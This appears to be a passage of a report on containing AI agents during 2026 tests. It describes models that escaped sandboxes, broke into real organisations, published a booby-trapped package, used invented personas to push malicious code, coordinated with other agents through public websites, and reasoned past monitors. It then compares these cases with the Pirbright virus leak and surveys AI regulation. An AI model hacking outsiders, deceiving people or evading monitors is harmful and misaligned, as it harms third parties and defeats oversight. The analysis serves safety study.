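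This is a serious limitation of sandboxing as companies usually practise it. Each agent's sandbox could work perfectly and still let through a message it was meant to allow. The problem is harder with personal assistants than it was at OpenAI, which could close its package store, because few people would want an assistant that cannot read their email. Somebody therefore has to monitor the messages the agents send each other.

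Verma's argument about lagging detection applies here. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology in December 2026, she noted that the AI companies had quickly tightened security after the summer's incidents.

Her argument fits the period from 8 to 19 July very well. Agents had internet access for more than eleven days without OpenAI's knowledge, and the company they attacked noticed before OpenAI did. Her argument fits May and June less well, because OpenAI's staff did see what was happening in those months. A better detector would have sent them more alerts, but under the rules at the time they might have let the run continue anyway.

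Detection will also become harder as operators run more agents. People cannot read messages as fast as 1,200 agents write them, so operators will have to use AI monitors, as OpenAI now does. METR's experience suggests that these monitors can make serious mistakes. Under OpenAI's plan, people still judge the monitor's most severe alerts, and they have 30 minutes to do it.

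## Tests run by others: a shared contractor and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI built and ran the box that its agents escaped in July 2026. Developers also have outside organisations test their models, because outsiders can offer a wider range of environments and independent judgement. The tester then runs the box, often with the model's usual safeguards switched off.

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests by the same contractor, Irregular. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had also reported an incident of its own.

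### The test that nobody knew was online

Irregular is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. Investors valued it at a reported $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag.

The prompt for these exercises told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and says that neither company knew about the connection until late July. It concedes that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem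 sooner.

Anthropic was more critical of itself a month later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which another company controlled for these tests. It generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the evaluations had finished. That spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but the effort missed evaluations, especially external ones.

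The false statement in the prompt made the open connection more dangerous, because a model that believes it has no internet access can mistake any real website it finds for part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the machines.

Irregular's staff made a second mistake. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers invented a name for the target company in one exercise and missed a little-known real website with a matching address, though they normally check for one. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release and has 48 to 72 hours to run them. It doesn't blame the deadline, but that schedule leaves little time for checking names or connections.

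Irregular traces the problem to a single exercise, whereas Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different exercises. Anthropic's version is easier to believe, because in two of its three incidents the attack had nothing to do with the shared name. One company became a target because of the name, but the open connection exposed everyone else on the internet too.

### What the models reached, and who found out

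Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four separate runs. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
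- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

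On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact all three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website, as OpenAI (2026) recounts. OpenAI learned of the fault because a competitor had searched its own records and alerted the contractor they shared.

Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) gives the main account of Google's case and compares it with the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Google's model, Gemini, got into three organisations' systems in May. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it found in public in the other two. Google published no technical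 report, so Raftari relies on statements to reporters and treats the details as provisional.

| Company | What its models broke into | The company's explanation | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, with a fourth incident found later | A misunderstanding with Irregular | 30 July and 9 September |
| OpenAI | One website | A misconfigured environment and a matching name | 4 August |
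| Meta | One organisation | A misconfiguration by Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Three organisations | Gemini believed the websites were part of the test | September |

Google reportedly did not disclose the break-ins at first because it judged that the three organisations had suffered no damage, though it said the organisations had been told. But Google was judging the seriousness of its own model's actions, and other operators might have learned from the case even if nobody was hurt.

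### One incident in 47,000 runs

There were three incidents in the 141,006 runs (individual attempts at an exercise) covered by Anthropic's first review, or about one in 47,000. Even a rate that low can produce more incidents, because developers run these tests in very large numbers. If each run independently had a 1 in 47,000 chance of an incident, the chance of at least one more in another 100,000 runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^100,000, or about 88%.

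Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000, which would put the chance of another incident between 36% and nearly 100%.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. A run could go wrong only if its environment had an open connection, and that was settled before the run began. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the runs took place in environments with an open connection and the rest were sealed. All three incidents would then have come from about 1,410 runs, a rate of one in 470. Another 100,000 runs in sealed environments would produce no incidents of this kind, while 100,000 in open ones would produce more than 200. The average rate of one in 47,000 would be badly wrong for both types of environment.

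Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it runs thousands of simulations before each release, so if the rate is close to one in 10,000, it should expect an incident every few releases. Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot partly because they usually came late, after hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking test are also full of attacks, so ordinary monitoring software raises alarms about nearly everything in them.

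Longer tests may increase the danger. According to AISI, it and Irregular had found earlier in the year that evaluators must let models work at length to see what they can do in hacking tasks. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a model that can't reach its intended target to look elsewhere.

### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, missed some of them. In August, staff found another batch of runs with internet access while gathering material for METR, which had investigated OpenAI's incident. In one of those runs, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed this fourth incident on 9 September.

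Preparing the records for METR, an outside investigator, exposed the gap before the investigation had started. Raftari concludes that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". Changing three incidents to four would not correct the rate, because the fourth incident came from outside the 141,006 runs used to calculate it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is about one incident per 120 million records, but this rate is no better as a measure of risk, since most of the records probably came from work in which such an accident was very unlikely.

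The wider search found all four known cases again, which is reassuring. But it used Claude to judge Claude, and Anthropic has evidence that such judges can be misled. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A search of this kind could miss another incident for the same reason, and we can't tell from the known cases how often that would happen.

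### What a shared contractor does to the risk

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner. Anthropic shared this weak point with competing companies.

Suppose four companies each hire a different contractor, and each contractor has an independent 5% chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. The chance that at least one company is affected is 18.5%, and the chance that all four are affected is one in 160,000. If all four use the same contractor, both chances are 5%. The average number of affected companies is 0.2 a year in either case. Sharing a contractor therefore makes incidents less frequent, but each one affects all four companies.

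A shared contractor can afford better security than a small firm with one client, and one fix protects all its clients. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Warnings can also spread quickly, as when OpenAI heard from Irregular two days after Anthropic had reported the problem.

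However, a client sees only its own tests, so it can't tell whether a competitor has had the same strange result, and the contractor has usually promised not to say. Irregular delayed its own public account until the affected customers had given theirs, out of respect for their processes. This is normal commercial courtesy, but it let the companies that had relied on the faulty environment describe the fault first.

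OpenAI and Anthropic also share an overseer. METR investigated OpenAI's incident, has agreed to spend at least eight weeks on Anthropic's, and has discussed a review with AISI. METR also runs its own tests, and on 31 August it reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during them. That scan may have missed something, as Anthropic's first search did. Few organisations have the skill to do this work, so METR is a sensible choice each time, but if its investigators tend to overlook a particular kind of failure, they may overlook it at every company.

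### A connection that AISI opened on purpose

AISI's staff deliberately gave agents internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. The staff also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

The tests compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other models took none in their 44 runs.

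AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, or about one in 12, is far higher than Anthropic's one in 47,000. The models and tasks were different, but the main reason is probably that all of AISI's agents had internet access. AISI's figure is therefore closer to the rate for an open connection in the invented example, and Anthropic's rate in the environments that were really open was probably much higher than its average.

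AISI's runs were not independent either. A single agent took most of the actions in one long effort. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for using the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public. Each agent was in its own sandbox, but the agents could communicate through a website they could all reach, much as OpenAI's agents had through the package store.

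In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert people, since no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

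### What AISI knew beforehand

AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models. It now says that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI had warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, that running agent evaluations without adequate safeguards could put critical systems at risk. It already had detailed network controls in all its evaluations except those in which agents were instructed to hack.

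AISI also had more recent warnings. On 21 July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on the same day, and Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July. AISI's tests began two days later with the connection open. AISI had only a few days to change its testing programme, and Anthropic had not yet said publicly that it had found anything. But delaying one comparison of two simulated networks would have caused very little disruption.

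The instructions had gaps too. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, although some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

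### The alarm, the pause and the repairs

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began checking within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI, by comparison, had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests on 19 July.

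However, the first unsanctioned actions had happened three days earlier. AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. The alert also depended on the agent choosing a conspicuous route. Because AISI allowed internet access, an agent that used an ordinary connection for the same purpose might not have set off any alarm.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. It had already notified GitHub, where most of the activity took place. It also released a 35-page technical report, which Pinsent Masons summarises. AISI has no models to sell and the incident embarrassed it, so its report is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion that the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were.

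AISI promised three main changes in August. Staff would have to justify internet access each time, and finer controls would limit what agents could reach. Monitors would watch each test live and could block actions. Designers would assume a capable model may exceed its instructions, and would check that every task could be solved in the intended way.

On 1 October, two months after the incident, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It had continued testing in the meantime. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, had carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks took place in simulations, so AISI could study the behaviour that had caused the July incident without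 exposing real people to it.

A follow-up on 23 October examined why Mythos 5 had pursued its attack. In August, AISI had listed the model's persistence alongside faults in AISI's own test, and had said the evidence about what the agent believed was mixed. The follow-up's title, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, emphasizes the model's role more than the August account did.

### A private chain and a public body

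Responsibility for the Irregular tests was divided. Irregular configured the environment and the AI company supplied a model without its usual safeguards, while the organisations that the models attacked had no part in the arrangement. Each company could point to somebody else. Meta pointed to Irregular, but in a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) also asked who at Meta had authority to approve weaker safeguards during tests. A company remains responsible for that decision even when it hires a contractor to run the tests.

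AISI alone chose to open the connection, ran the tests and wrote the report, so readers can trace the failure to a particular judgement that AISI did not update. It is much harder to tell from the public accounts which person at Anthropic or Irregular should have checked the connection.

AISI, the public body, was about as quick as Anthropic, though. It published seven days after discovering its incident, and Anthropic published six days after identifying its first three. The biggest difference was among the private companies, since Google's case became public only in September, after the other three had published. A chain of private companies may be as open as a public body if every company in it chooses to be.

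AISI's independence also has limits. It investigated itself, and in August it was still settling the scope of METR's review. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement that gave METR access to records beyond the period of the incidents and allowed staff to share confidential information. AISI also depends on voluntary agreements with the companies for access to their models, as Country News notes, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It can report its own mistakes without upsetting them, but publishing a report that blamed a company's model would be more awkward. The October follow-up on Mythos 5 suggests that AISI was willing to do so.

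### Bad configuration or bad behaviour

Some people think better practice will fix these problems. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping a test offline is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular similarly says the incident shows nothing notable about any of the models, because the real website lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it.

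Anthropic held much the same position in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' reasoning had included statements that the internet was simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted these statements as sincere. In September it said it should not have based such strong claims on them.

Mythos 5 was the main reason. It needed an email address to publish its package and tried hard to get one, even trying to obtain money for a phone number. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

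Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record after changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It gave up only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped of its own accord continued the attack in most of its reruns, so its stopping had been partly luck. Opus 4.7 had realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack.

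These results are hard to explain if the configuration was the only thing wrong, and Gemini's behaviour doesn't make them any easier to explain. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but, as Raftari points out, it stopped only after it had got in.

Newer models appear to behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If these rates held outside the simulation, the improvement would prevent five out of eight such attacks. Anthropic doubts that the results carry over so directly, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

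A sealed environment would have prevented all of the Irregular incidents, as Anthropic still maintains, so the engineers' remedy is better for tests that can run offline. But Irregular considers internet access critical for some realistic tests because real attackers use it, and AISI opened its connection for a similar reason. Raftari proposes checking every action against a machine-readable list of permitted targets, because a connected agent may be able to reach systems it isn't authorised to touch. The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

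Until such controls work reliably, an operator who opens the connection is also relying on the model to recognise real targets and leave them alone. AISI now says that good containment should not depend on this. Anthropic had no good measure of how reliably the model would do so, because its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

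## The Pirbright leak of 2007: what an inspected laboratory shows about containment

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have decades of experience with containment, under licences, graded rules and government inspection, while AI companies have been containing dangerous systems for only a few years. People who write about AI therefore often look to these laboratories for a model. In 2023 Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels, in a policy it has since rewritten, and modelled them loosely on the laboratories' graded rules, called biosafety levels. Under both schemes, precautions become stricter as the possible harm increases.

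In the summer of 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England. The site held licences for the most strictly controlled class of animal disease, and government inspectors had visited both of its main occupants within the previous eight months. Four official investigations followed, so the case is unusually well documented.

### Two scales for one virus

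Laboratory levels run from 1 to 4. Britain also sorts microbes into four hazard groups by their danger to healthy people. *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out these groups. Group 1 is unlikely to cause disease. Group 2 can make staff ill but is unlikely to spread to the public. Group 3 causes severe disease and may spread, though a treatment or vaccine usually exists. Group 4 causes severe disease, is likely to spread and usually has no treatment. High-containment laboratories keep their air pressure below that outside so that air leaks inwards, filter the air they release, and have staff shower on the way out.

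Foot-and-mouth disease affects cattle, sheep, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals but not people. The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* notes that the virus was therefore at the bottom of the scale for human diseases, although it was at the top of a separate scale for animal diseases. The two scales also required different precautions. Spratt's *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (2007) says that laboratories working with human pathogens at levels 3 and 4 had to sterilise liquid waste with heat, whereas Pirbright could first treat its waste with chemicals, which are less thorough. Outsiders can learn little from a level number, including an AI Safety Level, unless they know whose safety it measures and what it requires.

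### Two laboratories and one drain

A public body that funds biological research owned the Pirbright site. It leased the site to the Institute for Animal Health, which it also sponsored, and the institute sublet part of the site to Merial, a vaccine company. A much smaller company worked inside the institute's laboratories.

The site's two main occupants handled the virus on very different scales. Government epidemiologists told Spratt's team that the first herd had caught the disease between 12 and 25 July. In that period, the institute's scientists used about 12 millilitres of the strain that infected the herd, while Merial grew 12,000 litres, a million times as much.

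Both sent their liquid waste into the same drains. Merial first treated its waste with citric acid, which kills most of the virus but not necessarily all. The waste then ran through pipes under the institute's land to a treatment plant more than 50 years old, where caustic soda was supposed to kill the rest. Because the pipes might carry live virus, Defra's inspectors counted them as part of the highest level of containment. (Defra, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, licensed the site.)

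Merial's site director thought up to a tenth of the virus might remain in the debris from production. Spratt calculated that even if the acid killed 99.99% of this remaining virus, about a billion infectious units would enter the drain from the two batches Merial made that July. In an earlier experiment, a dose of 12.5 units had been enough to infect half of the cattle that inhaled it.

HSE had the drains surveyed after the outbreak. The surveyors found misaligned joints, corrosion and tree roots in the pipes, and some manholes had no tight seal. None of this would cause major concern in an ordinary drain. Someone who judged the pipes only as plumbing could honestly have called them acceptable, even though they were also part of the laboratory's containment.

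### What people knew, and who would pay

The institute, Merial, Defra and the public funding body had been exchanging letters about replacing the pipes since 2003. The institute's biological safety officer spent four years trying to get agreement on funding. The parties had concerns about the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for, and the plans kept changing because of a £121 million scheme to rebuild the site.

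The leak was a danger because the pipes were old and live virus was probably flowing through them. The institute's safety officer knew the pipes were old but did not know that Merial believed they probably carried live virus. Defra was in a position to know both facts, since it had taken part in the letters about the pipes and had told Merial in 2004 that the treated waste was still potentially contaminated.

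For *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, Anderson (2008) interviewed the Defra official who regulated the site. The official had known that live virus was probably entering the drains but had been confident that the final treatment plant would kill it before it reached the public sewer. He may have been right about the plant, but it could not treat virus that leaked out on the way there. Defra accepted the danger as what Anderson calls a "tacit risk" and never formally referred it upwards. Anderson concluded that nobody had put the whole picture together.

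Hilary Benn, the environment secretary, defended the government in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence*. He pointed out that £31 million had been spent on the site without the institute mentioning the drains, and that the institute was still discussing with Merial who would pay to replace them. This is a fair criticism, although the repair would have looked less urgent to an institute that did not know what Merial thought was in the pipe. Another minister said that the problems with the drains would have been dealt with if they had been known, which is hard to reconcile with four years of letters about the pipes. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee found Spratt more persuasive.

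### The department that licensed, inspected and bought

Defra licensed and inspected the institute and was also its biggest customer. Spratt says Defra funded about 65% of the work at Pirbright, while Anderson gives its share of the laboratory's expected income for 2007–08 as 43%. Either way, Defra was in an awkward position. Its research contracts were supposed to cover the laboratories' upkeep, and it had no extra money for this, so higher upkeep costs meant fewer projects. An inspector who insisted on expensive repairs could have been raising the cost of his own department's research.

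Inspection was limited. One veterinary official spent less than half their time on all the laboratories in the top animal category combined. The official usually visited once a year and did not test the equipment. Another agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, but the two agencies did not exchange reports. The maximum fine for breaking a licence was £5,000, and the local officials responsible for enforcement never used their powers. Merial had a similar conflict, because its site director was also in charge of most biosafety matters.

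A Defra official told the Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee that the regulatory system was not responsible for the escape, because biosecurity was the job of the site's management. Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the rules for the government, thought that an independent regulator who saw the letters would have made sure the drains worked. The managers were responsible, but a regulator's job is to step in when managers fail.

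### What the investigators could and could not establish

HSE and Spratt investigated for about four weeks and published their findings on 7 September. They were much surer of some than of others.

| Finding | Strength | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The virus came from the Pirbright site | Very little doubt | It closely matched a laboratory strain from 1967 that was in use there and was not thought to circulate in nature |
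| The drains could not contain a virus | Firm | The survey of pipes and manholes |
| Live virus entered the drains from Merial | Likely | The volume of virus, and the lack of data on how well acid treated the debris |
| Virus leaked into the soil | Likely | Damaged pipes and heavy rain, but no direct evidence of virus in the soil |
| Lorries carried it to the first farm | The most likely route | Lorries with uncovered soil from the site used the lane beside the farm |
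| Which occupant's virus it was | Not established | The virus differed from Merial's stock at five genetic positions and from the institute's at six |

The investigators identified the drain partly by elimination. HSE found no evidence that the air filters or solid waste disposal had failed, or that staff had acted maliciously. It also judged that Merial had met its duty to treat waste before sending it on, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). Live virus could therefore have entered a leaking pipe without Merial failing in that duty.

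The dates fit the lorry theory only loosely. Lorries passed the farm on 20 and 25 July, and the first sores in the herd date from about 26 July. Merial did not discharge the debris from its first batch until 22 and 23 July, so the lorries on 20 July could have picked up virus only from other waste. If the lorries on 25 July brought the virus, the disease developed in about a day, the shortest time known. The dating of the sores could be off by a few days, so either trip is possible.

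Spratt thought the pipes had probably been leaking for months or years, which makes it puzzling that there was only one outbreak. He suggested that the exceptional rain around 20 July had brought virus to the surface, or that a manhole had overflowed during building work nearby. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could prove either. The parties had still left the drains unrepaired, whether or not the virus escaped through them.

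### Eight farms, and everyone else's livestock

The disease reached eight premises in Surrey and Berkshire. Officials declared the outbreak over on 8 September and lifted the restrictions, then confirmed another case four days later. The virus had travelled 16 kilometres between two of the farms, and investigators had not established how by the time Anderson reported.

Culling and the small number of animals in the area kept the outbreak small, but its costs spread much further. The government banned the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain, and the last European export restrictions stayed in force until 31 December. Scottish and Welsh sheep farmers suffered badly because a second ban came just as they were bringing their animals down from the hills to sell. Spratt cites an estimate of £8 billion for the cost of the much larger 2001 epidemic.

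Some farmers sued the institute, Merial and Defra for negligence, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Their losses included animals they could not sell and the extra cost of feeding them. They had no part in the dispute over the pipes, while the organisations that put off the repair saved money, at least for a time.

### A second leak and a new regulator

Merial stopped production after the outbreak. The government granted it a new licence on 6 November, on condition that the drains were repaired. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial released virus into the drains again, but this time the repaired system contained it. Merial had not told the institute that production had resumed, even though the licence required the two to agree on how they would share information.

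The two leaks come close to an experiment. Communication was poor both times, but the virus got out in July, when the drains were faulty, and not in November, when they were sound. This supports the engineers' view that a good barrier can protect people even when those running the laboratory are careless. But four years of letters had failed to get the drains repaired, and it took the loss of a licence to get it done, in about three months.

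Callaghan's report, *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (2007), reached ministers that December. It found that Defra could not act as an independent regulator and recommended HSE instead. Callaghan had chaired the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, so he was not a neutral judge of it. But Spratt had already proposed an independent body such as HSE, and the government agreed. HSE took over inspection and enforcement on 28 April 2008.

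HSE later prosecuted the laboratory, by then called the Pirbright Institute, for breaches of its licence that had not released any virus. The institute, which had reported the breaches itself, pleaded guilty and was fined £22,000. The fine was small, but the previous enforcers had never brought a case.

### Counting escapes

Pirbright is one case, but a review by Blacksell and colleagues (2024) gives some idea of how often laboratories fail. They examined published reports of laboratory accidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people infected in laboratories and 16 accidental escapes of pathogens. They warned that relying on public reports had biased their results and called for a formal global reporting system.

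We can't calculate a rate from sixteen escapes in 22 years without knowing how many laboratories were operating. If there were 100, each would average one escape every 138 years. If there were 10,000, each would average one every 13,750 years.

The number of escapes is also uncertain. Investigators traced the 2007 virus to Pirbright because nobody expected to find a 40-year-old strain in nature. If the strain had been circulating abroad, they might have blamed an import. The November 2007 leak never left the drains, so it might not count as an escape, though the same failure a few months earlier might have caused another outbreak.

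A good safety record at one site can be misleading too. Pirbright had no known escape from 1960 until 2007, and Spratt suspected that this had made people complacent. Even a site with a 6% chance of an outbreak each year would have about a 6% chance of going 46 years without one.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The virus at Pirbright probably needed a chance combination of a damaged pipe, heavy rain, building work and a passing lorry to escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, looked for openings, shared what they found and were back on the internet 47 hours after staff rebuilt the package store. A capable agent could therefore exploit within days a flaw that might not let a virus out for years.

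Recovering from a leak of model weights is also different. Foot-and-mouth virus lasts up to three days on soil in summer, and officials can control an outbreak by culling herds and stopping animal movements. Anyone who steals model weights can copy them almost instantly, the copies do not decay, and nobody can be sure of having deleted them all. But weights need powerful computers to run, whereas a virus can multiply in any susceptible animal. The agents that broke out of tests in 2026 acted through connections that their operators could cut, so those incidents were more like the leaking drain at Pirbright than a theft of weights.

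Biologists can also measure much of what they are containing. They know which strengths of acid kill foot-and-mouth virus, roughly how long it survives and how little of it can infect a cow. AI developers have no comparable figure for how much internet access makes a particular model dangerous, so their levels rest on weaker evidence. Better measurements would help, but Pirbright had good measurements and still did not repair its pipes.

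Laboratories and AI sandboxes are most alike in their need for maintenance. Each laboratory at Pirbright had its own filters and showers, just as each of OpenAI's agents had its own sandbox, but both relied on shared infrastructure. OpenAI also left a publicly known Linux flaw unrepaired for weeks on the machine beneath its package store. Replacing a pipe or installing a software fix requires no new science, but somebody has to pay for it and accept the interruption. When one company owns the model, another runs the tests and a third supplies the computers, they can spend years discussing whose job that is, while running a risk that nobody decided to take.

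## The rules on paper: company promises, state laws and the EU AI Act

Merial needed a government licence to grow foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright, and after the leak it had to accept a condition about the drains before it could restart. No American or European law requires an AI company to get a licence before training or testing a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Companies instead work under their own policies, some voluntary agreements and guidance, a few state laws and the EU's AI Act.

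This section compares company promises, state laws and the EU AI Act by whether each sets a standard for containment, lets outsiders inspect it, requires the operator to report a breach, and carries a penalty.

The table begins with two companies' own rules for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The White House accord is a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, and the federal practices are guidance that three American agencies published that October. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act comes with a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

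| Instrument | Standard for the box | Outside inspection | Reporting of breaches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Its own goals, plus recommendations for the industry | A reviewer it selects, required in some cases | Notable lapses in safeguards, in periodic reports | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Its own thresholds and safeguards | When OpenAI chooses | No fixed duty | None |
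| White House accord | Companies to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires | To a committee of the board | None |
| Federal practices | Ten recommended practices | Recommended | Recommended, including near misses | None |
| California, SB 53 | The company writes its own and must follow it | Not required | Within 15 days, for a narrow class of incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
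| New York, RAISE Act | The company writes its own and must follow it | A new state office assesses developers | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | General duties, which the code spells out | The Commission can demand access | Required, within five days for serious cyber breaches under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

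Each American measure in the table either describes good containment or carries a fine, but none does both. The federal practices are the most specific about containment, but they are voluntary.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0.

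The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

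Some of the strictest rules about keepers are on that second list. Once AI can do the work of a top research team, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even malicious staff with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. This recommendation is stricter than any other company policy or law discussed here, but Anthropic has not promised to follow it alone.

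Two promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or have helped to double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
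- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until it has done as well as they have.

The first promise will seldom apply, because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise requires Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals' safeguards, which those rivals have little reason to reveal.

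These conditions may already matter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item written by AI, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Citing another organisation, it adds that by 10 November Anthropic had changed the wording in its stock market filing on its threshold for accelerated AI research from "may imminently meet" to "has met". This evidence is second-hand and the source is weak. If it is right, Anthropic must now get a full outside review whenever a published risk report on a model that meets this threshold leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

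### Was it ever a promise?

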